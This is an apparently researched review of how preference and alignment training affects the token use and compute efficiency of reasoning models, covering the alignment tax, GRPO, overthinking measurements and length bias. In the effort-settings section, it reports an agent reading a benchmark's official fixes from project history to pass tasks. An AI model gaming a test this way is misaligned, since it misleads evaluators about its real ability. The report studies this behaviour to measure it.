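# Does preference and alignment training make reasoning models more or less compute-efficient?

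## Reasoning models, alignment training and how the cost is counted

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI popularized the idea with o1 in 2024, and DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1 and described how it trained the model. Such models have since become a standard part of new releases, as Raschka recounts in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026). Researchers call the working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It is ordinary text in which the model may restate the problem, try a method, find an error and try something else before writing the answer that the user reads. The trace is often much longer than the answer, and a good part of it has no effect on the answer.

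Developers also put these models through alignment training, which aims to make a model honest, calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right), safe, or faithful to its task. This training changes what a model writes, so it can also change how much the model writes. It could increase the compute a model uses, since checking an answer for possible harm takes extra steps, or reduce it, since a model that admits it does not know can stop. Finding out which happens first requires a way to measure compute.

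### Tokens and what they cost

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The model generates tokens one at a time, and each requires a pass through the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

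That pass is where the compute goes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works out its cost from the hardware up. A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, which for Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters, makes 140 billion operations. The chip must also read the parameters out of its memory, though one read can serve a whole batch of requests from different users. For a single chip and short texts, Erdil's formula is

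time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

where p is the size of one parameter in bytes, B is how fast the chip reads memory, b is the number of requests in the batch and C is how many operations the chip performs per second. The first term is reading time and the second is arithmetic time. The two overlap, so the longer one decides. A bigger batch spreads the reading over more users, but only up to the point where the terms are equal. Beyond it, every token costs 2N / C seconds of chip time however many users share the chip. Halve the number of tokens and this cost halves with it.

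The formula leaves out the compute used for attention over earlier text, which is negligible when the text is short but not in a long trace. A plain token count therefore somewhat understates the compute used by the longest traces.

Tokens also take time, because the model generates them one after another. Erdil cites a top speed of about 150 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips in 2024. At that speed, the user waits more than a minute for a trace of 10,000 tokens.

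OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, although users of its programming interface cannot see them. A problem may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers. The guide includes a sample usage record in which 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in September 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the sample response would cost about six cents, including about five cents for reasoning. Developers can adjust the spending with an effort setting, which trades quality against speed and token use.

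Inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, is therefore roughly the number of generated tokens multiplied by the computation each one requires. When researchers compare one model before and after extra training, N stays the same, so they can just count tokens. When models differ in size, a token takes a different amount of computation in each, so researchers also need to compare operations or prices.

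### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is awkward to use for practical work. Developers then train it further with some mixture of three methods.

The simplest form of alignment training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses. If the responses contain reasoning traces, the model learns to reason in a similar way and at a similar length.

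Preference training uses judgements of which of two or more outputs is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model then trains to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs, making the preferred output more likely relative to the other one. Either method can unintentionally teach the model to write longer answers if the judges tend to prefer them.

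DeepSeek trained R1 using reinforcement learning with a correctness-only reward. The model attempts a problem, and a program marks the final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For mathematics the program is a symbolic checker, and for code it is a compiler or a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded putting the answer in the right format, but Raschka notes that it did not reward the content of the reasoning trace. DeepSeek had tried scoring the intermediate steps and found that it didn't help. Under a correctness-only reward, a right answer gets the same score whether the model used 300 tokens or 30,000, and whether it guessed the answer or proved it.

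DeepSeek's algorithm for this stage is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which it introduced with an earlier model called DeepSeekMath. The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each answer against the others. The score, called the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

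Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains that GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers instead. Suppose the model gives four answers and one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and the tokens in the wrong answers less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so training reinforces a useless paragraph in a right answer as much as the step that solved the problem.

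If all four answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (In practice, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, the formula includes a small constant to prevent division by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the prompt, even if one answer took ten times as many tokens as the others.

Adding a small length penalty, a term in the reward that makes longer outputs worth less, changes this case and can have a large effect on training. Suppose three of the four right answers earn 1.00 and the long one earns 0.98. The differences in reward are tiny, but so is the standard deviation, so after the division the long answer gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58. These values are as large as those that separated right answers from wrong ones.

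Dividing by the group's standard deviation also gives prompts with lopsided results more influence on the model's training. One right answer among eight gets an advantage of about 2.65, compared with 1 when half the group is right. Researchers have also identified GRPO's original objective as a reason training tends to produce longer responses.

Alignment training is defined by its aim and can use any of these methods. A developer might write examples of good refusals, collect preference pairs in which the honest answer is preferred, or reward the model for saying that a question lacks the information needed to answer it.

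### The alignment tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where many alignment researchers post, defines the alignment tax as the extra developer time, extra compute or lost performance that comes from ensuring an AI system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned one. The tax could range from zero, which would leave no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the loss of all performance. According to the entry, it is probably somewhere in between.

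"Cost" in that definition is broad. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's safety team, separated the performance tax from the effort of developing an aligned model and the delay before its release. The performance tax is the drop on some capability from the unaligned model's score, Z, to the aligned model's lower score, Z′. Researchers had usually reported this drop as points lost on a benchmark, but Leike proposed converting it into compute. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to raise its score from Z′ to Z, the alignment tax is T%.

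Leike's examples use best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the best. A model that needs best-of-2 on every task spends twice the compute, so its tax is 100%. A model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and a single answer on the rest, spends on average

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

times the original compute, a tax of 30%. Leike's post gives 40%, and a commenter corrected it. Multiplying 4 by 10% treats all four answers as extra, but the unaligned model would have generated one of them anyway.

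The definition leaves out the compute needed to pick the best of the four answers. It also assumes that more compute can restore the old score. If the aligned model has lost an ability, it may fail however many times it tries, and then no finite T exists.

Leike wanted a figure in compute for commercial reasons. A provider whose model costs even 10% more to run might lose many customers, because switching models is easy. A much larger tax could be acceptable within a research programme. Leike imagined automated alignment work that costs 1% of what it takes to develop a new AI system. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%.

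Work on reasoning models mostly measures the tax as lost accuracy. *Safety Tax* (2025) uses its title to mean the reasoning accuracy that models lost after safety training. The wider idea of an alignment tax goes back to Askell and colleagues in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) subtracts a model's reasoning performance before safety alignment from its performance afterwards, and if the result is negative, its size is the tax. This formula doesn't count tokens, so a model that kept its accuracy after safety training by writing twice as much would have a tax of zero by this measure and 100% by Leike's. Leike's measure is clearly better for questions of efficiency, but it is harder to apply because researchers have to record how accuracy changes with compute.

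*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed level of safety, either on a fixed set of tests or as the equivalent amount of training compute. Both measures need the fixed safety level, since without it a method could look efficient merely because it did little aligning.

### The case for a negative tax

The tax can also be negative. Leike noted that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, and cited a large effect in OpenAI's own evaluations of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. On average, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. By Erdil's rule of 2N operations, the smaller model does less than 1% of the arithmetic per token. But this comparison measured preference, and people may prefer a model that follows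 instructions well even if it isn't more accurate at any task.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (LessWrong, September 2024) argues from results of this kind that some alignment techniques make a system more capable because of its alignment properties, and that developers should look for such techniques because competition would then push every laboratory to adopt them. The main example is RLHF, which makes models less toxic. The leading laboratories all use it, probably more because customers prefer the result than out of concern about catastrophe. GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than its base version. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its alignment training made large models more capable, while models under about 10 billion parameters lost some capability.

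Commenters raised several objections to the argument. One described an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before acting. The same technique can check whether the action will work, what it will cost and whether it is ethical. Adding the ethical check takes slightly longer, so the alignment part adds a small overhead even though the technique as a whole is useful. The commenter thought RLHF must also add some overhead at run time, and that a model trained only to be helpful, with no reward for harmlessness, would be no less capable. The original posters replied that RLHF inherently improves both capability and alignment, and that the difference between GPT-4 and its base version goes far beyond refusals.

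Another commenter doubted that the GPT-4 comparison measures alignment, because turning the base model into GPT-4 involves two kinds of training. Teaching it to answer questions makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, while teaching it to withhold dangerous answers makes it safer and slightly less useful. A large gain in usefulness from the first could hide a small loss from the second.

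Another objection, based on opportunity cost, was that money spent on alignment is still a tax if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability. The authors answered that an alignment technique might itself be the cheapest way. They had also offered o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of a trace improves safety and ability together. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had never confirmed that it trained o1 like that, and the authors had less of an answer to this.

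The objection about run time applies most directly to inference compute. It is right if alignment training only adds steps to what the model would have done anyway. But training can also remove steps. For example, a model that learns to report that a problem cannot be solved as stated may skip twenty attempts to solve it. Only measurement can show whether the added steps use more compute than the removed steps save, and none of the post's examples includes a measurement of inference compute.

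### Comparing at matched accuracy

Measuring whether alignment training made a model more efficient requires comparing token use at the same accuracy. For example, a model might answer 80% of a set of problems correctly using 10,000 tokens per problem, then 76% using 5,000 after alignment training. The original model might also have reached 76% with a smaller token budget. If it needed 7,000 tokens per problem to do so, the training made the model more efficient. If it needed only 4,000, the training made the model less efficient, and the developer could have saved more tokens by lowering the effort setting.

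Fewer tokens count as a gain only in a matched-accuracy comparison, which measures how much compute each model needs to reach the same accuracy on the same tasks. Researchers run both models at several budgets, plot accuracy against tokens and read off the difference in tokens at a given accuracy. This follows Leike's definition but allows T to be negative, as it is when the aligned model needs fewer tokens. Researchers also have to decide beforehand how to score an honest "I don't know", because scoring it as a wrong answer will make honesty look like lost accuracy.

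*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in September 2026, makes a comparison close to this form. OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models both scored 53 on the firm's general index. Per task, Astra used 27,000 output tokens and cost $3.26, while Fable used 78,000 and cost $7.63. The comparison can't explain why Astra was cheaper, because the two models come from different companies and differ in nearly everything.

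Even with one model and matched accuracy, a compute saving can have several causes. If honesty training shortens a model's traces by 30%, the honesty objective may be responsible, because the model now stops when it lacks the facts. But if the developer included a length penalty in the same reward, the penalty alone may account for the whole reduction. Researchers can separate the two effects by training copies of the same starting model, one with only the honesty reward and one with only the length penalty. The traces may also be shorter because the model has lost ability and gives up early on hard problems. That loss would barely lower the score on a test of mostly easy problems, so accuracy needs to match on the hard ones too.

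Astra shows how easily these causes can be confused. Compared with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it used a third of the tokens per task on Artificial Analysis's coding index and scored seven points higher. On questions it could not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 51% of the time, compared with 92% for Sol. OpenAI had also trained Astra directly to finish tasks in fewer tokens and released no version without that training, so these results can't establish whether any gain in honesty caused the gain in efficiency, or the reverse.

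## How much reasoning is wasted

Alignment training can make a model use less compute at the same accuracy only if the model's reasoning traces contain unnecessary tokens, and they seem to contain many. Researchers use the term "overthinking" for reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. Their estimates of its share of a trace range from about a third to more than nine tenths, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they count as waste.

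### Cutting a trace to see where it could have stopped

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measure overthinking using step-wise truncation probing. They divide a finished reasoning trace at blank lines, merging short blocks until the steps average about 256 tokens. At the end of each step, they cut off the rest of the trace, insert the marker that ends the model's thinking, and have the model write its answer 16 times from the same preceding reasoning. The accuracy at that cut is the share of the 16 answers that are correct. They also test the model with none of the reasoning and with all of it.

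Let L(k) be the number of tokens in the first k steps, P(k) the accuracy after those steps, and n the total number of steps. The reference point, k\*, is the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. Two metrics follow from it:

Overthinking Ratio = 1 − L(k\*) / L(n)

Accuracy Degradation = P(k\*) − P(n)

The ratio is the share of reasoning tokens that come after the peak. The degradation is the accuracy lost between the peak and the end of the trace. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a trace of 4,000 tokens:

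| Tokens kept | Right answers out of 16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 2,500 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 4,000 | 12 | 75% |

Accuracy peaks at 1,500 tokens and again at 2,500, and the calculation uses the earlier peak. The Overthinking Ratio is 1 − 1,500/4,000, or 62.5%. The Accuracy Degradation is 87.5 − 75, or 12.5 percentage points. This model would have been more accurate, with well under half the tokens, if it had stopped at 1,500.

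Guan and colleagues applied the method to six open-weight models and 963 questions, with 16 traces per question from each model. The questions came from AIME (an American mathematics competition), MATH-500 (competition problems that these models find much easier), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The three models with "R1-Distill" in their names are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The figures below are averages over the four question sets.

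| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.6% | 4,963 | 41.1% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74.0% | 10,970 | 70.5% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 83.0% | 10,031 | 74.4% | 5.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9% | 8,548 | 66.7% | 13.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.2% | 7,576 | 64.8% | 9.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.1% | 7,598 | 68.6% | 8.9 |

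On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.0 points below the peak. Reasoning still raised the models' average accuracy from 36% with no reasoning tokens to about 72% with the full trace.

A higher Overthinking Ratio did not always mean greater degradation. MATH-500 had the highest ratio, 78.8%, and the lowest degradation, 1.8 points. On GPQA the ratio was lower, at 61.4%, but the models lost 17 points. The extra reasoning mostly wasted tokens on the easier mathematics, but it also reduced accuracy on the science questions.

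The waste also varies from one attempt to the next. Two traces from the same model on the same question differed in Overthinking Ratio by an average of 20 points. A fixed token limit for each question would therefore cut some traces too early and others too late.

### Other definitions give other shares

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, report a lower figure. In the five models they analyzed, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. These tokens count as waste whether or not the answer is right, so a model that settles on a wrong answer halfway through wastes half the trace. If a model finds the right answer early but replaces it with a wrong one near the end, little of the trace counts as waste, although truncation probing would treat it as a bad case of overthinking.

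In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the highest estimates, measured only on traces that ended in a right answer. They split each trace into steps at paragraph breaks and before words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", then looked for the shortest opening stretch after which the model gave the right answer when forced to answer at once. They counted everything after that stretch as redundant. They tested four models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and on 150 problems from MATH-500. Between 61% and 93% of the steps were redundant, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the median trace needed only its first step.

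DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps to find the domain of log x², although the first was enough. In the other 85, it derived the same result again in different ways and considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. On a base-conversion problem, it needed all 45 of its steps. Redundancy was lower on harder problems in all four models, but it was still 46–85% on the hardest problems in MATH-500.

Zhai and colleagues then gave the same truncated traces to gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that does not produce reasoning traces, and had it write the answer. Measured this way, the redundant share fell to 31–60%. Compared with the share measured when each model wrote its own answer, the drop was fairly small for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, from 69% to 58%, but large for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, from 91% to 31%.

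Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting an answer from its own style of writing. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that Qwen3 can solve many of these problems with almost no written reasoning, in which case the first step contributes little. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations because they never tested the model with an empty trace. Guan and colleagues ran that test, and their version of Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 59% of MATH-500 right with no reasoning tokens.

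| Source | Where the useful part ends | Share after that point |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Earliest peak in accuracy over 16 answers | 64% of tokens on average; 41–74% by model |
| Min and colleagues | The model first reaches its final answer | 41–52% of tokens |
| Zhai and colleagues, model as judge | First right forced answer | 61–93% of steps |
| Zhai and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini as judge | First right answer from the outside model | 31–60% of steps |

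Estimates of wasted reasoning differ even for the same model on much the same problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 has an Overthinking Ratio of 82%, but its redundancy is 61% when measured using its own answers and 52% using gpt-4o-mini's. Small differences mean little, because even Zhai and colleagues report two figures for DeepSeek-R1's redundancy on the same MATH-500 data: 69% in their main results and about 76% in their check on how they split the steps.

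### Losing a right answer

Overthinking can waste tokens and can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call these verbose and harmful overthinking, respectively. They cut each reasoning trace at every line break and append a sentence that prompts the model to answer immediately ("Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem"). If the model answers correctly from at least one of these partial traces, the extra reasoning was verbose if the full trace also ends in the right answer, and harmful if it ends in a wrong one.

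Most of their experiments used models that reason about images, but they also tested two models on text. On GPQA, Qwen3 finished with the right answer on 55.8% of questions. On another 22.1%, it reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised its accuracy to 77.9%. On AIME 2025, it reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one on 33.3% of questions, and stopping at the first right answer would have raised its accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%.

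These figures probably overstate the damage, because they count a model as having found the right answer even if it guessed correctly only once. On GPQA, where questions have four options, a model that guessed afresh at each of a hundred cuts would almost certainly pick the right letter at least once, and would then appear to have abandoned it. Caldarella and colleagues respond that if luck were the main cause, multiple-choice questions should show more harmful overthinking than open ones. In their image experiments, however, it affected 11% of solved samples on multiple-choice questions and 24% on open ones. AIME answers are also hard to guess, because they are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

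So luck can't explain everything, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Guan and colleagues' Accuracy Degradation is less sensitive to luck, since one lucky answer in 16 changes the accuracy by only six points. Their six models lost 17 points on GPQA, close to Caldarella and colleagues' result, but less than 5 points on AIME. The two results are only roughly comparable because the models and some of the problems were different.

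Caldarella and colleagues had another language model classify 4,842 harmful traces from the image experiments to find out how models lose right answers. Models misread the picture on a second look or changed their answer without a good reason more often than they made arithmetic errors. Arithmetic errors were not the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then switched to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

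Shortening the trace doesn't necessarily prevent this. Stopping the image models after two steps without a change of answer cut average length from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but it raised the harmful rate from 10.1% to 14.1% and lowered accuracy by about three points. The rule cut off some traces that had left the right answer and might have returned to it.

Long traces more often end in wrong answers, but that alone is poor evidence that the extra reasoning does harm. Zhai and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's attempts at MATH-500 by length and found 93% accuracy in some of the shorter groups and 44% in the longest tenth. Hard problems lead to both long traces and mistakes, so the same pattern would appear even if extra reasoning always helped. Truncation methods avoid this confound by comparing different points in the same trace.

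### Comparing models with each other

Another way to look for waste is to check whether a different model can do the same work in fewer tokens. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science, counting all output tokens, including those in the answer. Its results now include models released up to spring 2026.

Its clearest result is that a small model can use more compute than a large one. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B got 21.5% of the problems right and averaged 116,200 tokens, while Qwen3.5-397B got 67.5% right with 26,200. The large model is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. At an estimated two operations per active parameter per token, the small model did about 2.1 quadrillion operations per problem and the large model about 0.9 quadrillion, though the large model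 needs much more memory.

Some pairs of models come closer to matched accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort scored 82.5% with an average of 83,585 tokens, while GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 82.0% with 3,177. DeepSeek used about 26 times as many tokens, but at the listed prices its run cost $4.70 and OpenAI's cost $9.50, because DeepSeek charges much less per token.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 used 7,481 tokens on average, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, used 28,582. Overall accuracy was similar, at 83.0% for Opus 4.7 and 84.5% for Opus 4.6. But accuracy in mathematics fell from 88% to 81%, and a gain in science offset most of that loss in the overall figure. The newer model may well be more efficient, but these averages don't show that it does the same work with a quarter of the tokens.

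Du and colleagues removed the problems that nearly every model or almost none could solve, then picked those on which token use varied most between models. That is a sensible way to tell models apart, but it makes the gaps look larger than a user would see on ordinary work.

They also combine accuracy and tokens in a single score:

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + T / 10,000)

where T is the average number of output tokens. GPT-5.5 at medium effort scores 82.2, with 86% accuracy and 4,692 tokens. At its highest tested setting it reaches 90% accuracy with 13,271 tokens and scores 81.6. If the weight of 10 were 5, the higher setting would come out ahead. The ranking depends on how much accuracy a user would give up to save tokens, and no benchmark can settle that for everyone.

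### Turning up the effort

Effort settings allow a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the setting in eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They used AIME and GPQA questions and two sets of agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps and calls tools. The agent tasks were 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro.

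Higher effort usually raised accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model to run, scored 75.7% on AIME at low effort and 96.7% at its highest tested setting. To isolate the waste, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting, where low effort was evidently enough. On those tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, because the models did not cut their work short when a task was easy. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

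Some of the extra money went on checking. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 verification steps at low effort and 12.3 at high effort on Terminal-Bench tasks that it passed at both levels. Some also went on looking for existing solutions. The original SWE-Bench Pro files included each project's later history, which contained the official fix. Sol read the fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest setting. Its success rate rose from 61% to 77% between those settings, but was 59% at both after Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access. Most of the apparent benefit of effort therefore seems to have come from copying, although a test with only 44 tasks could have missed a modest real gain.

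Agents also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When Sol went from its second-highest to its highest tested setting on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Each agent attempted each task only once, so chance could produce such reversals. Sun and colleagues therefore looked at another benchmark with four attempts per task, and losses occurred there at about the rate expected from chance. These results show that higher effort doesn't guarantee success on a given task, but they don't establish that it does harm.

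Other work on effort settings also finds diminishing returns. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that token use grows faster than accuracy as effort rises, and that maximum effort lowered accuracy for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA and for GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) changed one model's effort setting and detected no difference in accuracy, although its margin of error allows for a gain of up to 4.7 points, which some buyers would consider worth the price.

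Switching reasoning off does not reliably lower costs either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning. An agent rereads its whole history at every call, so a longer run costs more even if each call is short. On the benchmark with repeated attempts, this input made up 69–91% of the cost, and reasoning tokens made up at most 15%.

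### What the measures leave out

All these estimates rely on hindsight to find the stopping point. Most use the correct answer, which a model doesn't have while it is reasoning. Min and colleagues use the model's own final answer, which is known only once the trace is finished. Guan and colleagues calculated how many tokens hindsight could save. If someone who knew the results chose the best place to stop each trace, the six models could match their full accuracy with 14% of the tokens. They would need 35% if that person had to set one token limit for all 16 traces of a question, and 71% if the only choice for each question was between full reasoning and none.

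Real systems have less information than any of these. When Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own effort setting from the task description, the choices were not consistently better than random ones. Starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest after a failure was at least as accurate as always using the highest setting, and for the median model it reduced cost by 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA. But this method needs a reliable outside check of the answer, which many users don't have.

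Truncation probing also has biases, most of which increase the estimate of waste. The peak is the highest of many noisy measurements, so its height is partly due to chance, and Accuracy Degradation can never be negative. Sampling four answers per cut instead of 16 would have raised Guan and colleagues' average Overthinking Ratio from 64.3% to 74.7%, and sampling more than 16 might have lowered it below 64.3%.

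The ratio also counts the whole trace as overthinking when a model gets a question wrong at every cut, because accuracy is zero throughout and its earliest peak is at zero tokens. Questions with no possible answer are the extreme case. Counting these traces as waste is fair in hindsight, but most people wouldn't call them reasoning past the answer, since the model never reached a correct one.

Another bias arises because the Overthinking Ratio doesn't count tokens in the answer. Guan and colleagues allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens and, for mathematics, prompted the model to reason step by step. A model whose reasoning they cut off early could therefore do some of the missing work in its answer.

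The hardest problem is deciding whether to count checking as waste. Suppose a model reaches an answer after 2,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time. It then uses 1,000 more tokens on a check that corrects half its mistakes. Probing would count the final third of the trace as waste in the 80% of cases where the answer was already right. Yet the check raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, and there was no way to tell beforehand which traces needed it.

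In the later parts of the traces Guan and colleagues studied, most steps left accuracy unchanged, and in some stretches more steps lowered it than raised it. Much of the late reasoning in these six models therefore probably wasn't worth the compute. But the averages don't separate checks from other kinds of step, so some late checks could still have been useful.

Alignment training could also raise the Overthinking Ratio by teaching a model to check finished answers for errors or possible harm. The ratio would then rise on every problem the model had solved before checking, even if the checks prevented serious mistakes on other problems.

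## How reward and preference training make reasoning longer

Long traces are largely a product of training. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave both models 500 competition mathematics problems in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Right answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, and wrong answers averaged 1,039 and 8,206. R1-Zero also solved most of the problems the base model got wrong, so some of the added length was probably useful. The rest could come from the judges, the reward or the training algorithm.

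### Judges who prefer longer answers

If people tend to choose the longer of two answers, perhaps because it covers more points, the reward model used in RLHF can learn that length predicts approval. The model being trained can then raise its score by padding its answers. *A Long Way to Go* investigated length correlations in RLHF in 2023, a year before the reasoning model o1 appeared. More recently, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports substantial length bias from training non-reasoning versions of Qwen3 against a reward model, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes a way to control length in open-ended tasks.

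DPO learns from the same kind of choices. For each pair of answers, it trains the model to widen the margin

β [ log( π(y₁) / π₀(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂) / π₀(y₂) ) ]

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred answer by 0.01. If the answer has 100 tokens, the bracket grows by 1. If it has 1,000 tokens, the bracket grows by 10. A long preferred answer therefore offers a cheap way to widen the margin, and nothing in the formula separates length from quality. The same arithmetic works against length when the longer answer is the rejected one, so the direction depends on the pairs.

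### What preference training does to the trace

Preference training can lengthen a model's reasoning trace even when the judge sees only the final answer, which is common. In that setup, a preference for long answers need not affect the trace directly. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA reports that responses could lengthen rapidly during RLHF, and that most of the increase was in the trace, although the reward model scored only the answer. NVIDIA distinguished this from reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing better work. A likely explanation is that longer traces led to slightly better answers and the reward did not penalize the extra tokens.

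*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that reasoning traces and answers both grew longer during training until NVIDIA strengthened the length penalties. The training combined preference rewards with rewards for checkable answers, so the growth can't be attributed to preference rewards alone.

Other developers report the opposite. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) finds that RLHF reduced repetition and shortened the traces on simpler questions. It also improved results in mathematics and coding, although the RLHF prompts included neither. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) gives figures for one small model before and after two stages of RLHF, measured on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench:

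| Stage of training | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.45% | 20,515 |
| RLHF with reasoning on | 68.51% | 13,098 |
| RLHF with reasoning off | 72.10% | 11,808 |

The model ended up more accurate while using 42% fewer tokens, which on this benchmark is a negative alignment tax by Leike's definition. But these figures don't separate the effect of the preferences from that of any length term in the reward, or the length of the trace from that of the visible answer. Nemotron 3 Nano's account distinguishes the trace from the answer, but it describes the growth in length without matching it to accuracy. None of these comparisons gives trace length, answer length and accuracy together, both before and after preference training.

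The reports may disagree because their models differed before preference training began. Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF came right after supervised fine-tuning, and a model that learns to imitate long traces can also copy their flaws. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that when Mistral added more long traces to the supervised training data for its Ministral 3 chat models, science and mathematics scores rose, but the models reflected and backtracked excessively. Preference training could shorten such a model's traces by removing reflection and backtracking that don't improve the answer, and could lengthen the traces of a model that started out terse. Testing this would require applying the same preferences to both kinds of model.

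### A reward with no price on tokens

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the root cause of overthinking is rewarding models only for correct answers, regardless of length. Asked whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B wrote 853 tokens, while GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace, used 13. This example illustrates the waste, but the two models differ in too many ways to show that the reward caused it.

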